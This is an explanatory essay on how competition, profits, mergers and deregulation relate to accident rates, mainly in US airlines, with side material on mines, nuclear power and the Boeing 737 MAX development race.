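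*Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018) tested whether accidents at a mine in one year predicted a death there the next, using data on 27,446 US mines from 2000 to 2012. Each permanently disabling injury multiplied the odds of a death by 6.6, and each lesser injury raised the odds by 10 to 19 percent.

Exposure explains most of this, because big mines employ more people and so have more accidents of every kind. When Yorio and Moore controlled for hours worked and for the other types of accident, the figure for disabling injuries dropped from 6.6 to 1.37 and the effect of lesser injuries disappeared. Each reportable event that injured nobody still raised the odds by about 2 percent. These events include roof falls, fires and explosions, which could easily have killed someone. This fits the idea that a precursor's cause matters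 more than the harm it happened to do.

### Careful firms can look worse

A safer firm can look more dangerous than its rival if it reports a larger share of its incidents. Suppose airline A has 100 incidents per million flights and reports 90 percent of them, while airline B has 150 and reports 50 percent. The official figures would be 90 for A and 75 for B. Rose warns of this bias in the US incident data.

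A merger can produce a false result in the same way. If A and B fly equally often, their combined reported rate before the merger is 82.5 per million. If B's staff then adopt A's reporting habits, the reported rate rises 36 percent, to 112.5, although no flight has become less safe.

Technology can change reporting too. In the mid-1980s, US air traffic control adopted software that automatically reported aircraft flying too close together. Near-collisions then appeared to rise even where they hadn't. Rose dealt with this by comparing airlines within the same year and each airline with its own average. This removes the effects of changes that affect all airlines equally and of lasting differences in how much each airline reports. It doesn't help if one airline changes its reporting habits partway through the period, as B does in the example.

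### Other ways to reach the wrong conclusion

Studies of how profit affects airline safety have to deal with endogeneity, because a crash can also reduce profit. In the two weeks after a DC-10 crashed at Sioux City in 1989, ticket sales for DC-10 flights fell by 36 percent, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. A crash also brings repair bills, damages and higher insurance premiums. Rose therefore compared each year's accidents with the previous year's profit, which those accidents couldn't have affected. This helps less if an airline's bad practices last for several years, because they could cause one crash that cuts its profit and then another the following year.

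Of the 35 airlines Rose studied, 11 had left the industry before 1986, mostly through mergers or acquisitions. If dangerous airlines are more likely to leave, a study of the survivors will make the industry look safer after consolidation, even if no airline improved.

Technical progress can hide the effect of a reform. Suppose better equipment cuts the accident rate by 5 percent a year, and a reform raises it by 20 percent. Ten years later the rate is still 28 percent lower than at the start, and the reform looks like a success. Researchers can compare the new rate with the earlier trend, but they have to assume the trend would have continued without the reform, and they need years of data to detect a departure from it. When Rose did this for US airlines, accident rates in 1987–90 were slightly above the trend, but four years weren't enough to tell whether that was chance.

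Difference-in-differences can separate the effect of a reform from progress that helps all firms equally, but it needs some firms that the reform didn't affect. It therefore can't be used when a reform applied to every firm at once.

Failures common to all firms are even harder to see. If every airline flies the same model of aircraft with the same hidden flaw, a comparison of large and small airlines will find no difference between them. Shared failures also reduce the amount of independent evidence. In 2024, a fault in one emergency generator at the Susquehanna nuclear plant counted as two precursors because it affected both reactors. The five firms, each with four clean years, together supply 20 independent firm-years only if their risks are separate. If they share a component whose failure would bring them all down, they supply only four independent observations, and the yearly risk could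 be as high as 53 percent instead of 14.

### When average harm falls and tail risk rises

A few events can cause most of the harm in an industry. The Flight Safety Foundation's *An Unfortunate Pattern Observed* found that ten crashes caused 98 percent of jet-passenger deaths on established US airlines from 1975 to 1989. Tail risk, the risk of such rare and very large losses, can move in the opposite direction from the risk of ordinary accidents.

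Suppose an industry has ten accidents a year that cost $1 million each, and a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a $1 billion catastrophe. Its expected loss is $11 million a year. A reform cuts ordinary accidents to four a year but raises the yearly chance of catastrophe to 1 in 200. The expected loss falls to $9 million a year, although a catastrophe is now five times as likely. Over the next 20 years, there is a 90 percent chance that no catastrophe occurs and researchers see only the fall in ordinary accidents.

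Something similar may have happened in nuclear power. Wheatley and colleagues compared accidents costing over $20 million before and after 1980, soon after the accident at Three Mile Island. The median cost fell from $283 million to $77 million, but the largest accidents became much larger relative to the rest. Part of the fall may reflect fuller reporting of small accidents. After 1980, the chance that an accident costs more than x follows roughly

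P(cost > x) = (x / $20 million)^(−0.55)

so about 28 percent of these accidents cost more than $200 million, 8 percent more than $2 billion and 2 percent more than $20 billion. With an exponent this close to zero, the formula has no finite average, and in practice the largest accident so far determines most of the total. Fukushima alone caused nearly 60 percent of the damage from all 174 accidents in the data, which run from 1946 to 2014. A study that ended in 2010 would have missed it.

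Engineers' models may also underestimate the risk of very large accidents. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) found that the models predicted far fewer very large losses than the record shows. Defenders of the models reply that engineers often apply them only to failures that start inside the plant. That omission is serious if *Comprehensive empirical assessment of nuclear power* (Ayoub and Sornette, 2022) is right that factors from outside the plant account for 95 percent of the risk. In that case, a new owner could improve maintenance and reduce precursor events but hardly change the chance of a disaster.

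### How to read a study that finds no effect

- Look at the confidence interval before the conclusion. If it includes a doubling of risk, the study hasn't ruled out a doubling.
- Count the accidents, not the flights or firms. Millions of flights with three accidents still give only three accidents to learn from.
- Check that the study divides by the right exposure, and that the merger or reform didn't change what a typical unit of exposure involves.
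- If the study counts incidents, find out who reported them and whether reporting changed at the same time as the market.
- Ask how a precursor would lead to the accident you care about. If nobody can describe the steps, a fall in precursors is weak reassurance.
- Check what happened to firms that left the market, and what else changed in the same years.
- Consider whether one failure could hit every firm at once, or whether one loss could exceed all the others combined. A comparison of average accident rates would reveal neither.

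## Did airline deregulation and later mergers change accident rates?

Before 1978, a federal agency called the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which US airlines could fly which routes and what fares they could charge. The Airline Deregulation Act ended these controls in stages, and the board closed in 1985. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) continued to enforce the safety rules, and the government still ran air traffic control.

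Deregulation is therefore a useful but imperfect test of whether freedom to set prices makes airlines less safe. The act applied to every airline at once, so there is no comparison group. *Making Sense of the Airline Safety Debate* (McKenzie, 1991) adds that the government had already relaxed some controls in the years before the act. In 1981 the government also fired nearly 10,000 striking air traffic controllers, which left fewer people to manage growing traffic.

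### The trend in accidents

Major US airlines averaged 46.5 accidents a year on domestic routes from 1955 to 1977 and 21.6 a year from 1978 to 1990, according to McKenzie, who favours deregulation. Fatal accidents fell from 6.3 a year to 3.8, and deaths from 168 a year to 122, although people flew far more. But accidents had been falling since the 1950s.

Rose therefore tested whether accident rates up to 1990 departed from the trend of 1955 to 1977. A simple form of the test is

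log(accident rate) = a + b × year + c × D

where D is 0 before deregulation and 1 afterwards. The b term captures the long decline and c any jump after 1978. If c were 0.1, accident rates after deregulation would be about 10 percent above the trend. Rose found no significant jump, and no significant change in the speed of the decline either. McKenzie and Shughart had expected deregulation to cost lives, but they found no effect on deaths per passenger-mile from 1964 to 1986.

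If airlines had skimped on maintenance after deregulation, a larger share of accidents should have begun with an equipment failure. That share fell, according to 1989 results from Clinton Oster and Kurt Zorn that Rose reports. Between 1970–78 and 1979–85, the established airlines' accidents per million departures fell by 54 percent, while the rate of accidents that began with an equipment failure fell by 71 percent. More reliable aircraft may explain part of the 71 percent drop, but the drop is hard to reconcile with a large cut in maintenance.

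Kennet (1993) studied maintenance directly in *Did Deregulation Affect Aircraft Engine Maintenance?*, using engine histories from the manufacturer Pratt & Whitney. After deregulation, airlines ran their engines for significantly more hours between major overhauls, but the engines didn't shut down in flight more often. Kennet concluded that airlines had responded to competition by timing overhauls better, and perhaps by doing better work during them.

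*A structural model of aircraft engine maintenance (replication data)* (Kennet, 1994) supports the same conclusion. It modelled an airline that weighs the cost of an overhaul against the risk of engine failure. The model fitted airlines' behaviour after deregulation but not before, so some of the earlier overhauls may have added cost without adding much safety. But the study covered only 42 engines, and poor maintenance can also cause crashes in ways other than engine failure.

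Critics of deregulation pointed to a rise in reported near-collisions in the air, from 311 in 1982 to 1,058 in 1987. McKenzie replied that the count had fallen to 456 by 1990, below the 1978 count of 504, and that most of the reports involved private aircraft. The count also depends on whether pilots fear punishment. When the government withdrew immunity for people involved in near-collisions, reports fell from 1,350 in 1971 to 231 in 1972.

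Freedom to set fares therefore probably did not cause a large rise in accidents at the established airlines in its first decade. These tests cannot rule out that it slightly slowed the improvement, because accident rates vary too much from year to year for them to detect a small change.

### New airlines

Deregulation also let new airlines into the market, and their record is more worrying. Arnold Barnett and Mary Higgins (1989) calculated that a passenger's chance of dying on a random domestic jet flight fell from 1 in 2.5 million in 1971–78 to 1 in 7.4 million in 1979–86. But in the later period, the chance was 1 in 11.8 million on established airlines and 1 in 870,000 on 19 new ones.

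The new airlines' figure is based on only three fatal accidents. According to Rose, three of the 19 airlines had one each, and the other 16 had no passenger deaths. If fatal accidents follow a Poisson distribution, a count of three is compatible with an expected number from 0.6 to 8.8. The new airlines' true risk could then have been about a fifth of the measured one, or 1 in 4.2 million. That is still almost three times the risk on established airlines, so bad luck in the new airlines' own count probably doesn't explain the whole gap. But the figure is an average and doesn't describe any particular airline, since most had no deaths.

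Barnett and Higgins also concluded that deregulation had raised the average risk of flying by about 60 percent, since 1 in 7.4 million is about 60 percent higher than 1 in 11.8 million. This estimate assumes that the established airlines would have been just as safe under regulation. McKenzie objects that deregulation might have made them safer, because they flew more and so gained experience faster. It might also have made them less safe, in which case 60 percent would be too low. McKenzie adds that regulators might have admitted some new airlines anyway.

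New airlines look safer in studies of all accidents than in studies of fatal accidents alone. One study of 25 entrants in 1982–85 found no significant difference from established airlines. Another, of 105 airlines, found that entrants had fewer than half as many accidents per departure as established airlines, after controlling for other differences. But Oster and Zorn found 0.90 fatal accidents per million departures at the newer jet airlines in 1979–85, compared with 0.22 at the established ones.

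The new airlines had more fatal accidents but not more accidents overall, and inexperience may have been the reason. Rose found that airlines with more flying experience had fewer fatal accidents and incidents, but found at most a weak link between experience and total accidents. Oster and Zorn found that pilot error caused more accidents per departure at the newer airlines.

The result also depends on which airlines count as new. Some studies include World, a former charter airline that had two accidents in roughly 39,000 departures. Others include airlines that had already flown within California for decades. But Oster and colleagues cite later work in which new airlines also had worse safety records in the early 1990s, which makes chance a less likely explanation. New airlines probably added some risk, at least while they were inexperienced, but that isn't evidence that competition made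 established airlines careless.

### Small towns and connecting flights

Deregulation allowed large airlines to abandon unprofitable routes to small towns. Commuter airlines, which flew smaller and often propeller-driven aircraft, took over many of these routes. From 1979 to 1985, commuter airlines had 1.27 passenger deaths per million boardings, more than three times the rate of 0.38 for large established airlines.

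That comparison exaggerates the change in risk. The commuter airlines that replaced jets were usually the largest and safest ones, and they made fewer stops on the way. Rose reports Oster and Zorn's figures for 60 routes where this happened:

| Way of travelling | Deaths per million boardings | Takeoffs per trip | Deaths per million trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large established airline | 0.38 | 1.59 | 0.60 |
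| One of the 20 largest commuter airlines | 0.67 | 1.30 | 0.87 |
| Car | – | – | 1.9 to 2.3 |

Passengers who had to switch from jets to commuter airlines faced about 45 percent more risk, but those who switched from driving cut their risk by more than half. The commuter airlines also offered more than twice as many departures, which probably attracted some drivers.

In 1978 the FAA tightened its safety rules for commuter airlines, with stricter requirements for pilots, training and maintenance. These airlines' passenger death rate then fell by more than half. Without the new rules, moving passengers onto commuter airlines might have caused more deaths, so the accident record reflects the combined effect of looser economic regulation and tighter safety regulation.

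Large airlines also began to route more passengers through hub airports. The share of trips with a change of plane rose from 27.3 percent in 1978 to 32.8 percent in 1990. If all the remaining trips were nonstop, flights per trip rose by about 4 percent. This increase offset only a small part of the 54 percent fall in accidents per flight between the decade before deregulation and the decade after it.

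### Lives saved on the roads

Cheaper flights may have saved lives by leading some people to fly instead of drive. McKenzie and John Warner estimated that deregulation cut car travel by nearly 4 percent, or 43 billion miles a year, and prevented about 1,700 road deaths annually.

Rose doubted that so many people had switched from driving to flying. With two people in each car, 43 billion car miles would become 86 billion passenger-miles by air. Yet air travel had grown by only 140 billion passenger-miles between 1975 and 1985, and many of the additional trips must have been trips that people wouldn't otherwise have made. Rose noted that even a fifth of the estimated switch would save over 300 lives a year, more than the number of passengers who died on US airlines in any of the previous ten years.

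McKenzie's more cautious calculation uses an FAA assumption that only 5 percent of the additional air travel replaced driving. Deregulation added an estimated 671 billion passenger-miles of flying from 1978 to 1988, so about 34 billion would have replaced driving. At 0.887 road deaths per 100 million passenger-miles, deregulation would have saved 298 lives in 11 years, or about 27 a year.

McKenzie overstates the case in arguing that even this estimate supports the view that deregulation saved more lives on the roads than it could have taken in the air. If Barnett and Higgins were right that risk rose by 60 percent, the increase would account for about 46 of the major airlines' 122 deaths a year, which is more than the 27 lives saved on the roads. If deregulation saved 300 or more lives on the roads, the benefit there would clearly be larger. The effect can also work in reverse, since a merger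 that raises fares may send some travellers back to their cars even if the airline is as careful as before.

### Mergers after 2005

GAO examined six mergers, from US Airways and America West in 2005 to Alaska Airlines and Virgin America in 2016. By 2022, competition had increased on busy routes and decreased on quiet ones. The market share of airlines with very low fares rose from 4 percent in 2007 to 13 percent in 2022. Spirit, one of the largest of these airlines, stopped flying in May 2026.

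None of the 40 merger studies GAO relied on appears to measure safety. They cover fares, delays, cancellations, the choice of flights and airlines' efficiency. The search terms GAO lists include "delay" and "cancel" but nothing about accidents or safety, so the review may have missed studies that measure safety.

One of the 40 studies suggests how a merger could affect safety, although it measured only delays. Average delays rose by 0.4 to 1 minute at three merged airlines in the two years after they combined their operations, and the increase later faded at two of them. Almost three years after US Airways and America West merged, their pilots still couldn't agree on a joint seniority system. Combining two workforces might therefore create a period of higher risk.

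### Concentration and injuries

*Aviation Economics* (Sleiman, 2021), a doctoral dissertation, tested the link between concentration and safety more directly, using data on 850 accidents and incidents at US airlines from 1995 to 2018. The model predicts how many people on board were injured, fatally or not, from the captain's age and experience, the aircraft, the flying conditions and the national HHI that month.

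Injuries per event were higher when the market was less concentrated. A one-standard-deviation fall in the HHI (147 points) was associated with an increase of about 450 percent. Sleiman infers that airlines facing less competition invest some of their extra profit in safety, and argues that this counts in favour of mergers.

The effect is too large to believe. The national HHI ranged only from about 720 to 1,250 over the period. Across that range, the estimate implies that an accident in the least concentrated month would injure over 400 times as many people as a similar one in the most concentrated month.

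The design also measures how severe accidents are, not how often they happen. Suppose an industry has nine accidents that injure one person each and one that injures 91, an average of 10 injuries per accident. If competition prevents five of the small accidents, fewer people get hurt, but the average rises to 19 and Sleiman's method would count this as a decline in safety.

Other problems make the estimate fragile:

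- The model removes differences between years, which include most of the effect of the mergers. What remains is mainly variation between months of the same year, and seasonal changes in traffic or weather could affect both the HHI and injuries.
- Every airline has the same HHI in a given month, so the 850 events provide at most 288 separate values of it.
- Nearly all the deaths occurred in the 19 events that destroyed an aircraft, so a few disasters may have a large influence on the result.

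The peer-reviewed *Economic Pressures on Airlines' Safety Performance* (Stamolampros, 2022) counts US airlines' monthly accidents and incidents. This is closer to what a merger regulator would want to know, though it combines accidents with less reliably reported incidents. The study includes the national HHI among its variables, but its summary of findings doesn't mention concentration. It links a worse safety record to higher fuel prices, higher interest rates, stock-market volatility and past accidents. The omission doesn't show that concentration has no effect, and a single national figure doesn't allow a comparison between airlines that merged and those that didn't.

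### The record since the mergers

In February 2009, a Colgan Air flight crashed and killed all 49 people on board. US airlines then had no passenger crash on that scale for almost 16 years, until a regional jet and an army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people.

The long period without a major crash began during the wave of mergers, but the mergers didn't necessarily cause it. After the Colgan crash, Congress ordered new limits on pilots' working hours, and airlines shared more safety data with one another and the FAA. Oster and colleagues also report that the worldwide accident rate fell by 42 percent between 2000 and 2011, a decline that American mergers can hardly explain. The 2025 collision doesn't show that the improvement has ended, since a single crash could easily be chance.

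US airlines also began to use larger aircraft. GAO found that, on the busiest routes, the average number of seats per flight rose from 134 in 2007 to 166 in 2024, while daily flights per route fell from 79 to 67. Fewer takeoffs should mean fewer accidents, even if airlines are no more careful than before.

None of this evidence shows whether the mergers made flying safer or more dangerous. A difference-in-differences study could compare how accidents and incidents per departure changed at merging airlines, after they combined their crews and maintenance, with how they changed at airlines that didn't merge. But few large airlines would be left for comparison, because the four largest US airlines all merged with another airline between 2005 and 2013.

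## Do airlines with low profits have more accidents?

Critics of airline deregulation argued that price competition would cut profits and that poorer airlines would then skimp on safety. Profits are easier to study than deregulation, because they differ between airlines and from year to year. Most studies find that less profitable airlines have somewhat more accidents, especially if they are small. A few find no link, or find that more profitable airlines have more accidents.

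### Rose's study of 35 airlines

Rose measured profit by the operating margin, the share of revenue left after operating expenses but before interest and taxes. An airline with revenue of $100 million and operating expenses of $95 million has a margin of 5 percent. Rose's Poisson model predicts the number of accidents an airline has in a year from its margin the year before. The model controls for the number and average length of the airline's flights, its experience, the share of its flights that were international, and whether it flew in Alaska, where accident rates were about three and a half times as high.

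An airline whose profit margin was 7.6 percentage points higher (one standard deviation) had 7.4 percent fewer accidents the next year. At the accident rate of the early 1980s, that means 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. Accident rates in the same data fell by about 7 percent a year, so a large improvement in profits was associated with about the same reduction as one year of the general decline. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a 14 percent fall in accidents to a rise of just under 1 percent. For fatal accidents, the estimated effect was about three times as large.

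Good managers might make an airline both profitable and safe, in which case profit itself would have no effect on accidents. To test this, Rose compared each airline with its own long-run average. The link between low profits and accidents became stronger, so lasting differences in management can't explain it. Temporary differences still could, for example if new managers improved an airline's finances and its maintenance in the same few years.

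The effect also seemed to depend on the airline's size. The table shows the estimated change when an airline's margin was 5 percentage points above its own average.

| Airline's departures per year | Number of airlines | Accidents the next year | Reported incidents the next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 75,000 | 15 | 13 percent fewer | 19 percent fewer |
| 75,000 to 225,000 | 14 | 9 percent fewer | 13 percent fewer |
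| Over 225,000 | 6 | 3 percent fewer (could be zero) | 4 percent more |

The differences in the accident column could be chance. The incident figures are more precise and differ clearly by airline size, but they cover only 26 airlines from 1981 to 1986 and depend on what airlines reported. International flights had at most 5 percent as many reported incidents as Rose's model would predict for similar domestic flights, probably in part because the FAA hears less about events abroad. If airlines in financial trouble report fewer of their incidents, the true effect at small and medium airlines is larger than the table shows. This underreporting might also explain why large airlines seemed to have more incidents after good years.

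Rose suggested that large airlines can raise money more easily in a bad year and that the FAA may watch them more closely. The second explanation requires the FAA to have enough staff. Flight Safety Foundation (2026) reported in March that a federal agency had found that the FAA lacked the resources to oversee one major airline's maintenance effectively.

Rose warned that the result "does not argue for or against economic deregulation". Judging deregulation would also require knowing how it changed profits and whether regulated airlines had provided too much safety or too little. Rose suggested that the FAA could use the finding to decide where to send its inspectors.

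### Earlier and later studies

Devra Golbe (1986) found slightly more accidents at the more profitable of 11 large US airlines in the 1960s, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. Rose later found that profits had little effect on accidents at large airlines, so Golbe's and Rose's results conflict less than they seem to. *Financial Influences on Airline Safety* (Rose, 1987) also found no link between the industry's overall profits and its accidents.

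William Evans (1989) studied about 100 airlines from 1970 to 1987 and got nearly the same estimate as Rose's 1990 study. But Evans used each airline's profit in the same year as its accidents, so part of the link between low profits and accidents may come from crashes that reduced profits.

*Debt, moral hazard and airline safety* (Dionne, Gagné and colleagues, 1997) used Canadian data to examine how airlines' debts and other finances relate to their safety. Moral hazard is the carelessness of someone who doesn't bear the full loss if things go wrong, such as a firm that takes risks with its lenders' money. The study found that more profitable small airlines had more accidents, the reverse of Rose's result. Groff (2008) reports this finding in *Oversight of Air Carriers Experiencing Financial Difficulty*, a review for the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US crashes.

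*Financial health and airline safety* (Noronha and Singal, 2004) used credit ratings instead of profits. A rating one full letter grade higher was associated with a 10 percent lower chance of an accident or incident. Ratings are meant to predict whether an airline can pay its debts, so they may reflect coming trouble that last year's profit does not. Groff points out that only the largest airlines issue bonds and so have these ratings. The study therefore suggests that financial health matters at large airlines too, contrary to Rose's result.

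Raghavan and Rhoades (2005), in *Revisiting the relationship between profitability and air carrier safety*, used more years of data from after deregulation and again found more accidents at less profitable airlines, especially small regional ones. Fardnia, Kaspereit and colleagues (2020), in *Financial performance and safety in the aviation industry*, found the same link among 110 airlines in 26 countries. They also found that airlines were safer in countries with stricter regulation and stronger law enforcement.

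All these studies share a weakness, because an airline's managers influence both its finances and its safety. Stamolampros avoided part of this problem by studying the world price of fuel, which airline managers don't set. A 10 percent rise in the price of jet fuel was followed three months later by 8 to 9 percent more accidents and incidents across the US industry. The median month had five, so the increase was less than half an event. The result was statistically significant only with a delay of exactly three months, which makes it less convincing.

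### More accidents near the profit target

Peter Madsen, a management researcher at Brigham Young University, found a different pattern in 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007. According to the university, accidents were most likely when an airline's profit was close to its target. Accidents were 7 percent less common for every 10 percent that profit was above or below the target. If the effect compounds, an airline with a target of $100 million would be about 20 percent less likely to have an accident if it earned $70 million or $130 million than if it met its target.

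The data included 915 accidents, from fatal crashes to a baggage cart hitting a plane. Madsen repeated the analysis with 5,829 incidents and found the same pattern.

Madsen's explanation comes from the behavioural theory of the firm, as The Daily Universe's *BYU Study Finds Link Between Airline Profitability and Risk* (2012) notes. In this theory, managers judge results against a goal rather than seeking the highest possible profit. When the goal is just within reach, people take more risks to meet it, often without realising. An airline far above its goal doesn't need to take those risks, and one far below couldn't reach its goal with a small saving on safety.

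This could explain why earlier studies disagreed, since most of them looked for a straight-line relationship. If most airlines in a sample are below their profit targets, higher profits bring them closer to the danger point and appear to cause accidents. If most are above their targets, higher profits move them away from it and appear to prevent accidents.

In Madsen's summary, airlines were safest when their financial results were much better or much worse than in the recent past. This pattern doesn't prove that managers were chasing targets, because other causes could produce it. Very profitable airlines can afford more maintenance, and inspectors may watch airlines in obvious trouble more closely. FAA guidance lists unpaid bills and bankruptcy among the signs that an airline may need extra attention.

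Low profits can also make an airline more cautious in some decisions. INSEAD's *Less profitable airlines are more safety conscious than highly profitable ones* describes research by Vibha Gaba and Henrich Greve on how airlines responded to accidents that destroyed an aircraft. Among airlines with above-average safety records, those with low profits increased their aircraft sales by 55 percent and those with high profits by 29 percent. Gaba and Greve argue that a financially weak airline might not survive another crash, so its top managers sell models that seem unsafe. But airlines short of cash also sell aircraft to raise money, which they could need more urgently after a crash. Greve adds that staff lower down may still cut costs in ways that reduce safety.

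### From rivalry to maintenance to accidents

Competition can cause accidents through low profits only if more rivals reduce an airline's profits, lower profits lead it to spend less on safety, and lower safety spending causes accidents.

Researchers have good evidence that safety spending prevents accidents. Dionne and colleagues found fewer accidents at airlines that spent more on maintenance per departure, and Fardnia and colleagues also linked maintenance spending to lower accident rates. But accidents also affect spending. If an airline spends heavily after a crash, a simple comparison can make safety spending look useless or even harmful. Wang, Hofer and Dresner (2013), in *Financial condition, safety investment and accident propensity in the US airline industry*, accounted for this and found that safety investment reduced accidents.

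Spending is still a crude measure. A rising maintenance bill may mean that an airline has become more careful or that its aircraft are wearing out. Savage adds in *Competition on the Basis of Safety?* that even safety professionals can't say exactly how much a given amount of training or maintenance will improve safety, because accidents usually happen only when several defences fail at once.

It is less clear that low profits lead airlines to spend less on safety. Wang and colleagues tested this directly and found that an airline's financial condition affected neither its safety investment nor its accidents. Stamolampros found some indirect evidence for the link. When fuel prices and interest rates rose, inspectors later found more violations of workplace safety rules at airlines, and more violations were associated with more accidents. But these rules mostly protect employees, so violations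 don't necessarily mean that an airline is neglecting its aircraft. Employee satisfaction, measured from online reviews, had no significant effect on accidents, and Stamolampros concluded that managers' decisions mattered more than staff stress. However, the reviews covered only 80 months, compared with 286 for the violations, so that test could more easily have missed an effect.

Accounting makes this link harder to find. Maintenance is an expense, so an airline that cuts it by $5 million raises its operating profit by $5 million that year. If the cut is dangerous, the airline reports a higher profit while becoming less safe. Savage notes that even a very careless airline may go several years without a visible rise in its crash rate. A study that compares accidents with the previous year's profit could therefore miss the harm, or even wrongly link the higher profit to a good safety record.

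A 2005 crash shows how hard it is to trace an accident to an airline's finances. A seaplane operated by Chalk's Ocean Airways, a small airline, lost its right wing after takeoff from Miami, killing all 20 people on board. The NTSB found that the airline's maintenance programme had failed to find and properly repair fatigue cracks in the wing, and that the FAA had failed to correct the programme's weaknesses. Chalk's had cancelled flights several times for maintenance. According to Groff, FAA guidance suggested that inspectors should have adjusted their oversight in response to the airline's finances and staff turnover, but they didn't. The NTSB's finding on the cause doesn't mention the airline's finances, and better-funded maintenance might still have missed the cracks.

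The studies of airline mergers found that fares rose on routes that lost a competitor, which should raise margins there. But an airline's overall margin also depends on its other routes, fuel costs, wages and demand. Rose's study didn't estimate how competition affects profits.

### Why higher profits don't make the case for mergers

If a merger between two large airlines raised their margin by 3 percentage points, Rose's estimate for large airlines implies that they would have about 2 percent fewer accidents, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5 percent fewer to 1 percent more. Such a merger would raise profits at the largest airlines, where Rose found the weakest link between profit and safety.

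Even that estimate may not apply to a merger. It comes mostly from comparing an airline's good and bad years, when fares, costs and demand all change. A merger raises profits partly by giving passengers fewer airlines to choose from, which also makes it harder for them to avoid an unsafe one. Combining two workforces could add risk too, however profitable the new airline is.

A merger can also change the profits of airlines that take no part in it. If the merged airline raises its fares, small rivals may earn more. If it cuts its costs and charges less than they do, they may earn less. Rose found the strongest link between low profits and accidents among small airlines, so the industry as a whole could become more dangerous even if the merging airlines became safer.

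Stamolampros estimated the effect of concentration directly. There were fewer accidents and incidents in months when the national HHI rose, but the result was significant only at the 10 percent level. The model also uses the monthly change in the HHI, so it provides little evidence about the years after a merger, when concentration stays high but no longer rises.

A merger is probably easiest to justify on safety grounds when a strong airline buys a small one that is running out of money. Rose's 1987 paper adds that a crash would lower what a buyer would pay for a failing airline, so owners who hope to sell have a reason to keep up maintenance that they wouldn't have if they expected to go bankrupt.

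Regulators can also inspect struggling airlines more closely without changing who owns them, but they have found it hard to decide which airlines need it. The FAA once tried to keep a list of "distressed carriers" but couldn't defend its ratings. A 2005 government audit found that few inspectors asked for financial data, and that one airline's bankruptcy took six months to appear in the inspectors' database. In 2006 the FAA gave inspectors a scoring guide whose warning signs include selling aircraft, losing valuable suppliers and putting off spending on things like training.

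## What happens to safety when rivals race to be first?

A race to launch a product can put pressure on a rich firm as well as a poor one, because the firm is short of time rather than money. An airline that loses a price war earns less on every ticket, but a firm that loses a race to launch may find that its customers have already signed with a rival.

### Competing on price and competing on time

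Firms that compete on price gain by cutting costs, but firms racing to finish first have reason to drop any work that delays them, even if it costs almost nothing. Patent law, for example, rewards the first inventor to file, and according to a review in Jotwell, some scholars worry that inventors hurry to the patent office instead of refining their inventions.

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, model the same choice for scientists. A team that works on a project for time m expects a reward of

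e^(−rm) × P × Q(m) × [π × F + (1 − π) × S]

where P is the project's potential value, Q(m) the quality of the work, r the discount rate and π the chance of finishing first. F and S are the shares of the credit that go to the first and second teams. More time raises Q but lowers π.

Suppose a team that doesn't discount future payoffs can reach a quality of 0.70 in six months or 0.85 in a year. Without a rival, it takes the year. With a rival, it has an 80 percent chance of finishing first if it takes six months and 50 percent if it takes a year. Its expected payoff is its quality multiplied by the expected value of its place. If first place is worth 1 and second 0.4, taking six months yields 0.70 × 0.88 = 0.62 and taking a year yields 0.85 × 0.70 = 0.60, so the team takes six months. If second place is worth 0.7, the payoffs are 0.66 and 0.72, so the team takes the year. A rival therefore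 lowers quality only if second place is worth sufficiently less than first.

The model also predicts that the most important projects will be the most rushed, because they attract the most competitors. Models of AI races assume a similar trade-off between speed and safety.

### Why Boeing updated an old design

Boeing and the European company Airbus make nearly all large airliners. In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its A320 with new engines that were expected to cut fuel use by up to 15 percent. Boeing responded with the 737 MAX. The fullest official account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, and Republican members called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps,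 House Says*. But much of its evidence comes from Boeing's own emails and interviews with Boeing managers.

In January 2011 the head of Boeing's airliner division, James Albaugh, told employees that he saw little business case for putting new engines on the 737, which dated from the 1960s. He expected Boeing to design a new small aircraft for the end of the decade. That spring, American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for more than ten years, reportedly warned Boeing that it was about to order hundreds of aircraft from Airbus.

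In July, American ordered 260 aircraft from Airbus and promised to buy 200 from Boeing. Half of the Boeing aircraft would be 737s with new engines, which Boeing did not formally decide to build until August. Updating the 737 was faster and cheaper than designing a new aircraft. One industry analyst estimated that the update would cost about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new design.

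### From new engines to two crashes

The new engines were larger, and the 737 sits low to the ground, so Boeing mounted them further forward and higher on the wings. In some conditions this made the nose more likely to pitch up, which can cause a stall. Boeing therefore added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. The aircraft had two sensors that measured its angle to the oncoming air, but MCAS relied on only one of them.

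Boeing also wanted to spare airlines the cost of retraining pilots in a simulator. It had agreed to cut Southwest Airlines' price by at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required such training for pilots who already flew the previous 737. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so Boeing could have lost nearly $400 million. In 2013 Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because presenting it as new might lead to more certification work and training. Managers also rejected a backup speed indicator that year, partly because of its cost and the chance that it would lead to simulator training.

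The schedule added pressure. Boeing managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room, and in 2012 the company cut 2,000 hours from its testing of the aircraft's electronics.

Some employees saw the danger. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to react when MCAS activated wrongly, and described the result as "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes pilots will react within four seconds. In 2015 an employee asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. Even so, in March 2016 Boeing gave MCAS more power to move the stabiliser at low speeds and did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if the system failed. Hours after managers approved the change, FAA officials who did not know about it agreed to Boeing's request to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual.

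The FAA relied on Boeing employees, called authorised representatives, to check on its behalf that the design met the rules. At least four of them knew about the 10-second test, but the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of the representatives who responded reported "undue pressure".

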